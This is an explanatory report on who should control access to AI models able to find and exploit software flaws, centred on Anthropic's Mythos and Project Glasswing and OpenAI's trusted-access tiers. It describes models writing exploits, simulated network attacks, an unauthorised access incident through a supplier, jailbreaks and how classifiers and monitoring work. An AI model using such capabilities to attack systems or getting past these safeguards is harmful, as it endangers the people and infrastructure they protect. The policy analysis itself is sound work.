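# Who should decide access to dangerous AI capabilities: AI companies, governments or trusted partners

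## What is being decided, and who could decide it

Some AI models can search computer code for security flaws and write programs that exploit them. Companies normally sell their models to anyone who signs up. But during 2026, AI companies and the US government held back several models with this ability, or let only chosen organisations use them. The question of who should control access became urgent in April, when Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos and gave it to a small group of organisations instead of the public. People now disagree about whether such choices should be made by the company that built the model, a public authority, or a group of vetted partners.

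### One skill, two uses

SQLite is a small database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in it that only attackers knew about. In *A summer of security*, Kent Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, credits the agent and the company's intelligence on attackers' plans with preventing an attack.

Finding a flaw of this kind means reading the code, spotting an input that the programmers did not plan for, and working out what the program does with it. Defenders and attackers both do this work, and they could ask a model for help in identical words. The defender then writes a patch to repair the flaw, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real. The ability is called "dual use" because it serves both defence and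 attack.

In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working exploit for a flaw that had no patch. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for administering computer systems. The group planned to use it on many targets at once, but its own mistakes probably hindered the plan. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a patch followed.

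Attackers will probably gain more than defenders from such models in the near term, according to *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. AI shortens the work of finding a flaw and writing an exploit. Defenders also have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems that people are still using, and AI speeds that up less. Developers test every repair before release to avoid accidents like the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024, an example given in Ee and Kraprayoon's *Beyond Glasswing* (2026).

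If defenders get a model months before attackers have anything similar, they can use that time to find and fix flaws. This head start is the main benefit of restricting access, but it is short. The National Academies do not expect limits on access to last, since comparable models spread by many routes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only six to nine months. It also argues that restrictions draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems and concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

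### Degrees of access

A company's options range from locking a model away to publishing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Once the weights are published, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can take it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting only researchers with checked credentials download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists.

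More often, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets the public send requests to the model. As safeguards, it trains the model to refuse some requests and uses filters and monitoring. It can relax some of these safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, limit the model to a few partner organisations, or allow no outside use at all, though its own staff may still use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and sets a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules.

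One model can be offered at two of these degrees of access at once. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Stimson Center explains that Fable is Mythos with extra safeguards that pass requests on risky subjects, including cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model. Partners had access to Mythos itself. A decision about access therefore concerns a particular user and a particular set of safeguards as much as the model.

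### Where the idea came from

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) set out the reasoning four years before Mythos. AI developers at the time were debating which of their models and code to publish. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought they should ask how people get to use a model, because a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can keep the file and still let people use the tool, with limits on what they can do with it.

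Publishing only part of a model does not limit people to good uses. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online had the complete chatbot, and the rest could not run it. Shevlane argues more generally that no amount of know-how lets someone do only good things with a technology.

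Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting. Modification controls stop users from retraining a copy of the model to remove the use controls. Both are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor how people use it, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

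In May 2025 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, applied this kind of thinking to cybersecurity and coined the term "differential access". IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches, which get stricter as a model's capabilities grow. Developers would promote wide use of lower-risk capabilities, favour certain defenders when giving access to medium-risk ones, and deny the highest-risk ones to all but a select few defenders.

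This changes the aim, which for Shevlane was mainly to prevent harmful use. Ee and Kraprayoon, looking back on the 2025 work, say that the "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders, and that the purpose is to widen it. That requires helping defenders as well as keeping models from attackers, because a hospital or a water company also needs staff and money to make use of a model. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that managed access delays benefits, makes a company's claims about its model hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

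The IAPS work of 2025 offered its method to developers. In a later IAPS memo, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' own programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead. Shevlane had already responded to the criticism that structured access gives developers power over everyone else, replying that governments could regulate access decisions or developers could hand them to another body. Shevlane added that publishing a model does not share out that power either, because each user becomes free to do as they like with the model but users gain no collective say over how others use it. That is a fair answer to people who want everything open, but it does not help someone whom a company has refused access.

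### Five decisions inside one

"Who decides access?" sounds like a single question, but any restriction involves at least five decisions.

Somebody has to set the capability threshold, the point at which a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Several laws and bills base it on the amount of computation used in training, because a company knows that figure in advance. Michelle De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that computation is a poor measure of danger, since a little additional training can make a model more capable without pushing it over the limit. De Mooy would use the computation figure only as a first screen, alongside direct tests of what the model can do.

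Somebody then chooses who qualifies. In a paper for Aspen Digital (2026), Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the telecoms company Comcast suggest choosing organisations whose failure would harm the country's security, economy or public safety, or whose technology is especially likely to yield useful findings. The conditions of use cover what an approved user may do with the model and what the user owes in return, such as keeping the model secure and sharing what the user learns. Monitoring means checking that users keep to those conditions. Withdrawal and appeal cover who can cut a user off and where that user can contest the decision.

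No single body has to hold all five. Shevlane compares AI access with the sale of alcohol, where the government sets the minimum age and shops refuse under-age customers. For an AI model, a legislature might set the threshold, an expert body might write the rules on who qualifies, the company might check identities and watch for misuse, and a tribunal might hear appeals. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) supports such an arrangement for advanced AI in general, with several partly independent centres of control that monitor one another.

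A weakness of splitting the work is that one body can formally hold a decision while another supplies the only evidence for it. For example, if the government sets the threshold but the company runs the tests, the company's results determine whether the threshold applies.

### The three candidates

Under lab discretion, the company that built the model decides who gets access by its own rules. It knows the model best, and it can decide quickly because nobody else has to agree. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that a developer may notice a jump in capability or signs of misuse that no customer could observe in time, and that this justifies strong authority over release and over access to dangerous capabilities. The paper does not extend that authority to how customers use a model in their ordinary business.

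But according to the Comcast paper, power grids, telephone networks and banks all run on different software, and no AI developer knows all of it, so a private list of users will leave gaps. Such a list also affects competition. Firms that get the model early gain an advantage over their rivals, and those left out have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or connections.

A government can bind every company in its territory, and voters can remove it. It may also know things about foreign attackers that no company knows. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect some form of government review to be necessary, but they worry that security agencies lean towards secrecy and central control, that officials in a hurry may see a ban as their only option, and that company executives may hesitate to report a dangerous ability if doing so could bring on a crackdown.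 Governments also have their own interests. In a separate essay, Leicht notes that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, might want to know which flaws a new model can find so that it can use them before anyone repairs them.

Trusted partners usually receive access but have no say in who gets it. The Comcast paper proposes giving them a share in the decision, following the way security researchers report flaws. Before the late 1980s there were no settled rules for this. Some researchers published flaws at once, and some software makers denied that the flaws existed. Over the years, response teams, companies and standards bodies agreed on a procedure that gives the maker time to write a patch and gives honest researchers legal protection. The paper proposes that existing councils of government and industry work out rules for early access to AI models in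 a similar way. Flaw reporting is a good precedent for open rule-making, but a partner with a vote on access could use it to keep a competitor out. Comcast itself runs the kind of network that would be high on any list of partners for early access.

### What each decider stands to gain or lose

An honest decider can still choose badly. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $100m and benefit its users by $200m, but carry a 1% chance of causing $50bn in harm. The expected harm is $500m, so society would lose $200m on average. But the company would bear only a tenth of any harm, because most of it would fall on people who could never collect damages. Its expected cost is therefore $50m, which leaves it an expected profit of $50m, so it releases the model.

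If the chance of harm fell to 0.1% and an official made the decision, the expected harm would be $50m and society would gain a net $250m from the release. But the public would blame the official for all of the harm and give credit for only a tenth of the $300m in benefits. The official would therefore see the release as a $20m loss and block it.

| Invented figures | 1% chance of harm | 0.1% chance of harm |
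|---|---|---|
| Society | −$200m | +$250m |
| Company | +$50m | +$95m |
| Official | −$470m | −$20m |

On these figures, society should accept a release when the chance of harm is below 0.6%. The company would accept one when the chance is below 2%, and the official only when it is below 0.06%. Both are honest and careful, but they choose wrongly because each one's share of the harm differs from their share of the benefit. The company gets a third of the benefit, so it would choose correctly if it also bore a third of the harm.

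In real decisions, nobody knows the chance of harm to within a factor of ten, and the company, which has the best information, has a reason to guess low. Blocking a release may also only postpone the harm if someone else will publish a similar model within the year.

### Five tests of accountability

In August 2026 US senators asked the administration how it would classify models as security risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. De Mooy put similar questions to the government in the same month. They apply just as well to a company that turns away a security researcher. Five tests follow from them and from the incentives above, and they can be put to any gatekeeper, meaning whoever decides in a given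 case:

- A published standard. People should be able to tell in advance whether a restriction will cover them. Secrecy about testing methods does not rule this out: for decades, De Mooy notes, American export rules stated openly which strengths of encryption they covered while the government kept its methods of assessment classified.
- Reasons given. Whoever is refused or cut off should get a written explanation that refers to the standard. De Mooy would let the government black out only what national security strictly requires.
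- A decider without a stake. The gatekeeper should not profit from the answer, whether in sales, in an advantage over rivals or in a stock of unpatched flaws. None of the three candidates passes this test cleanly, which makes the other four matter more.
- Independent review. Someone outside the gatekeeper's control should be able to examine the evidence and overturn the decision.
- A remedy for error. There should be a set route back to access. For government reviews De Mooy proposes a time limit, after which the company may release the model unless officials name a legal power to stop it.

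A gatekeeper that has just learned of a serious jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, cannot wait for a hearing. It can act first and give its reasons within days, as long as a review follows and a wrong decision can still be reversed. Delay also harms organizations that depend on these models. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks now build on them and can lose a service overnight because of a decision they had no part in.

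## Anthropic chooses the first users of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after its own staff had been using the model for six weeks, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Nine are technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement did not name them.

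Anthropic promised these users up to $100m in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed in and $125 per million the model produced. Anthropic also gave $4m to groups that look after open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, received $2.5m through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5m.

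### What the model could do

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what its security researchers saw in about a month of testing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they put a program and its source code in a sealed-off part of a computer with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with an exploit if the guess was right. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy filtered out trivial findings.

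A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. At that price, $100m in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of this size, but a criminal group could also afford one. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model overnight for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

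Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was more novel than its ability to find them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, states that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally contains an attack, and that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had already repaired. Mythos still did better than the older models when the testers removed those two flaws.

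The best outside evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos also failed a second simulation built around industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos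 cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed both simulations in May.

Some security experts think Anthropic exaggerated. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) offers no test results to support this. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence reports a better argument from other sceptics, who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. However, OpenAI kept the version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards for vetted defenders. The British results show a real improvement over earlier models in April, but they also suggest that Anthropic's lead was weeks or months, which fits the company's forecast that rivals would soon catch up.

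### How Anthropic handled the five decisions

Anthropic did not follow a published rule when it restricted access to Mythos. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, but according to a footnote in the system card, the policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic judged that Mythos was too capable for general release. That judgment may well have been right, but it doesn't show other developers what level of capability would justify a restriction, or help customers predict whether Anthropic would hold back its next model.

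At launch, Anthropic wanted organisations responsible for critical software, and it let open-source maintainers apply through an existing programme. In June it added a test based on the harm an attack could cause. It said that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives that figure as Anthropic's own estimate but does not explain how to calculate it, so a water company, for example, could not use it to check whether it should be included.

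The conditions of use limited partners to defensive cybersecurity work. Partners that joined in June also had to meet security requirements before they got access, which Anthropic did not list in its announcement.

Anthropic monitored requests with automated classifiers that sorted them into three groups: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; exploit development, which is sometimes innocent but could do great harm; and searching for flaws, which is usually innocent. The classifiers flagged all three but blocked none, to avoid hindering defenders. In a public release, Anthropic planned to block all of the first group and most of the second. With Glasswing, it relied on having chosen trustworthy partners, and on somebody acting on the alerts if any partner proved untrustworthy.

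Neither the launch announcement nor the June one mentions a way to contest a refusal or a withdrawal of access.

### What the partners decided for themselves

Partners chose which of their systems to examine and what to do with the findings. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, scanned its most essential systems and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5m transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

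The partners also influenced the programme's secrecy. At first, they had to keep their findings inside Glasswing. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) said that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset. Their reasons included a fear of exposing sensitive findings (Quartz, 2026). But companies outside the programme often run the same software and need the warnings just as much. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that smaller banks, for example, depend on partners such as JPMorganChase to tell them about flaws in shared systems. The same article quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objecting to any contract that stops an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk.

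In May Anthropic told partners that they could share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including regulators and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for reporting flaws. Each partner still decided whether to share, so an outsider such as a small bank might now receive a warning but has no right to one.

Open-source maintainers had a different role, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of their projects itself and sent them reports. Maintainers decide whether and how to fix a flaw and whether to publish an advisory. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to them when they disagree about how serious a flaw is. But Anthropic sets the deadlines, normally publishing details 90 days after the report and aiming for seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, it goes to an outside coordinator.

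### Ten thousand flaws and far fewer repairs

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reported that the company's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for how many of these flaws the partners had repaired, saying that details would help attackers while repairs were under way.

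Better figures are available for open-source software because Anthropic keeps a public count. By 22 May, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that day's count for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
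|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November. These percentages are low partly because repairs normally take time and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But most candidate flaws never reached a maintainer, because a human expert normally reproduces each one first, and the security firms Anthropic hired had reviewed only 6,376 by November. Maintainers are also short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

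Organisations that could repair their own code did much better. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos. Companies also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a scanning tool sold by Anthropic, which ran at the time on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers. This weakens the argument for restricting access to gain time, because the time is useful only if people can make repairs. A maintainer who already has more reports than they can read gains little from a better tool for finding flaws.

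At launch, Carlini and colleagues wrote that hired experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. By May the experts had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62%. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, later compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for flaws that both had rated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 92% of these flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51% those ratings. Anthropic did not say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, so the true number of serious flaws may be lower by a similar proportion.

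Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it showed 202. Schneier makes the broader complaint that Anthropic asks for trust but keeps the data to itself. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint for each open-source flaw it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint is a string of characters that anyone can later compare with the full report to confirm that Anthropic has not changed it. Outsiders can eventually check individual finds this way, but not the partners' total, which is the figure people quote most.

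### A leak and an argument about numbers

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to an online chat group that collects information about unreleased models, and had gained access through the systems of an Anthropic supplier. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. It also relays Bloomberg's finding that the group had not used the model for attacks and still had access when the story appeared. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems.

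So two weeks of monitoring had either missed the intruders or failed to stop them. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that they had gained access to Mythos before CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks. The damage seems to have been small, and this kind of leak is easier to repair than some others. Anthropic kept the weights, so the intruders could only send requests to the model, and the company could cut off their access.

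At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to admit about 70 more organisations, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House told the company it was opposed. An official anonymously told Bloomberg that the reasons were security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that talks were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that the two sides were only beginning to recover from a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its models. That dispute makes it hard to tell how much of the White House's objection was about security.

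Simple arithmetic gives the security worry some support. If, for illustration, each organisation with access had an independent 1% chance of leaking it over some period, the chance that none of 50 organisations leaked it would be about 61% (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times), so the chance of at least one leak would be 39%. That chance would rise to 70% with 120 organisations and 87% with 200. To keep it at 39% with 200 organisations, each would have to cut its own chance of a leak to 0.25%.

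Nobody knows the true chance for each organisation, and it surely differs between a large bank and a small charity. The calculation also assumes that a leak at one organisation does not change the chance of a leak at another, which is false if many of them use the same supplier or if one group of attackers tries them all. Suppose that all 200 could leak only through a single shared contractor with a 1% chance of failing. The chance of any leak would then be 1% instead of 87%, but all 200 would leak at once. The average number of organisations that leak is two in both cases.

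The April leak came through a supplier, which a count of partners would not include. A cautious gatekeeper would therefore examine contractors and shared systems before worrying about whether there are 120 partners or 200. It would also weigh the benefit of adding each partner, because the 51st adds about as much risk as the 50th but might protect many more people.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, well above the 120 that the White House had opposed. Many were in fields that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said that it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand, but not what the government had asked for or why 200 organisations were acceptable when 120 had not been. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*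 notes that the company named neither the new partners nor their countries. By then lab discretion no longer fully described the arrangement, because Anthropic was choosing users in consultation with a government whose views reached the public only through leaks and a line in a company announcement.

### The case for letting the company decide

In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defends Anthropic's decision to restrict access to the model. Mowshowitz argues that selling it to the public would have given attackers ways into almost all the world's software. Anthropic could also have exploited those flaws itself, but chose not to. On this view, the company showed restraint that many organisations would not have shown.

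Anthropic was also the only organisation able to act. Mythos was too capable for most of the standard tests to be useful, so Anthropic's researchers learned what it could do by running it on real software for weeks, when few people outside the company had the model. A regulator without access could not have known that there was anything to restrict. Outside testers can also find out what a model can do, as the AI Security Institute showed, but only after a company gives them the model. The Comcast paper's objection still applies, because a company can know its model without knowing whose software most needs protecting.

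Anthropic could act quickly because a company needs no new law to decline to sell. It went from first internal use to a restricted launch in six weeks. The US government was still arguing over an executive order on the subject in May and signed a scaled-back version in June, CyberScoop reports. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wrote in an article for the center that Anthropic was behaving like a regulator because the government had left a gap that someone had to fill. Rostoum was describing the situation more than praising it, and also observed that the AI companies were writing the rules themselves.

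The need for speed justifies Anthropic's decision of 7 April better than its conduct afterwards. The company had eight weeks between the launch and the June expansion, which was more than enough time to write down its selection criteria and security requirements. Keeping flaws secret does not require it to hide who can apply.

### The case against

The main objection is that Anthropic profits from choosing who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as the best of both worlds for the two companies, which can make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from criminals, as both consider selling shares to the public. Schneier calls Glasswing a fantastic PR move. Anthropic can answer that it gave up public sales of its best model, which its own policy did not require, and handed out $100m in credits. That is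 a real cost, but smaller than it looks, because a credit costs Anthropic only the computing power behind it, not the list price, and introduces a large customer to a product it will later pay for.

None of this evidence shows that Anthropic restricted Mythos for the money. In April, restricting access was both cautious and good publicity, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution and publicity conflicted.

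A second complaint concerns the firms Anthropic did not choose. Axios reports that security companies scrambled for access and that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had access from the first day, while many of their competitors did not. Anthropic's defence is that its partners' software protects everyone who uses it. That argument works well for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, whose repairs reach billions of people, but less well for a security vendor, which also gains a better product to sell against its rivals.

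Anthropic's later steps have reduced this problem in one way and added to it in another. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), Anthropic said it would build the model's successor into its partners' security products. A hospital could then receive a suggested patch without being able to ask the model for an exploit. This spreads the protection far beyond the list and is safer than giving everyone direct access. But the hospital buys the protection from one of Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic chooses those partners, though other vendors may register their interest.

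Companies that Anthropic rejects also have no independent way to appeal. A company turned down in May could lobby harder or wait, and lobbying favours firms with money and contacts. Anthropic says Glasswing was always a stopgap. At launch it suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually take over such work, and in October it moved Glasswing's members into a programme with published tiers to which security teams can apply. Applications are fairer than lobbying, but a rejected applicant can still turn only to Anthropic. The June and August announcements did not mention the independent body again.

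## Access for verified users at OpenAI and Anthropic

Instead of inviting users, a company can publish what applicants must prove and admit those who prove it. OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Security workers who verify their identity and purpose get a model that refuses fewer of their requests.

Defenders and attackers can word a request identically, so a filter that examines only the text must allow both requests or block both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for also checking the user.

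A week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves, and promised clear, objective criteria for access. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. It also let the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test the model and its safeguards.

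### What an applicant submits

The software developer Willison (2026) noted that individuals send a photo of a government identity document, which an outside company, Persona, processes. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also runs know-your-customer checks, like those banks use, and looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

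Organisations fill in a form about themselves, their contact person and the work they plan to do. An authorised employee confirms that the answers are true and goes through an identity check. OpenAI's terms require the organisation to use the model only for authorised defensive work, keep access within its own staff and report any suspected misuse. If someone breaks the terms using the organisation's credentials, the organisation must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, and the usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. A large bank can take on that risk more easily than a three-person testing firm.

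OpenAI then reviews the application using criteria that are less objective than the April promise suggests. In June, it listed the criteria as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. Applicants can prove their identity with a passport or company registration, but they can't know in advance how OpenAI will judge their ability to strengthen the field.

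### One request at three levels

By May the programme had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with looser filters, for work such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also carry out authorised attacks to test a system's defences.

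OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differ. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a publicly documented flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asks for a test against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and reports that it took control of a test server.

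OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for approved users, mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. OpenAI was therefore offering the public GPT-5.5, with safeguards, when it was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld.

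### Keeping access and losing it

An identity check is of little use if someone can steal the account afterwards. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to log in by a method that resists phishing (the use of fake login pages to steal passwords). Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection.

OpenAI later required every individual member to own a physical security key, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy from it. A passkey stored on a phone is not enough. OpenAI moved the deadline from 1 September to 1 October.

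Individuals who turn off the extra security or remove their only key can lose their approval. To regain it, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and go through another review, and OpenAI does not guarantee they will pass. The terms for organisations let OpenAI suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

### One model under two names

Anthropic still offers Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users, a split it introduced in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are still the same underlying model.

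A classifier checks each request before the public model answers, and the system blocks or diverts the risky ones. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same method for GPT-5.3-Codex, with suspicious requests going to the less capable GPT-5.2. A harmless request that triggers the classifier may therefore still get an answer, but a worse one. Outside the risky subjects, the loss in performance can be small. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

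If a jailbreak defeated all of Fable's safeguards, an anonymous user would have roughly the same capabilities that Mythos customers had to prove their identity to get. On 2 June Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of a model with such capabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 the same month, and the model soon went offline for a time because of a US export order.

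### The programmes in December 2026

In August OpenAI split its programme, now part of a set of security products called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to Anthropic, its Cyber Verification Program had a single tier in July and covered only two families of weaker models, Opus and Sonnet. In October Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers. The table is based on OpenAI's rules as of the end of November and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

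| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; use of GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2 and other models for analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming flaws |
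| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attack tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI keeps its most capable models for Red because of its test results. In August it delayed GPT-6 Astra after the model reached "Critical" on the company's own scale of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later released Astra to the public with stronger safeguards.

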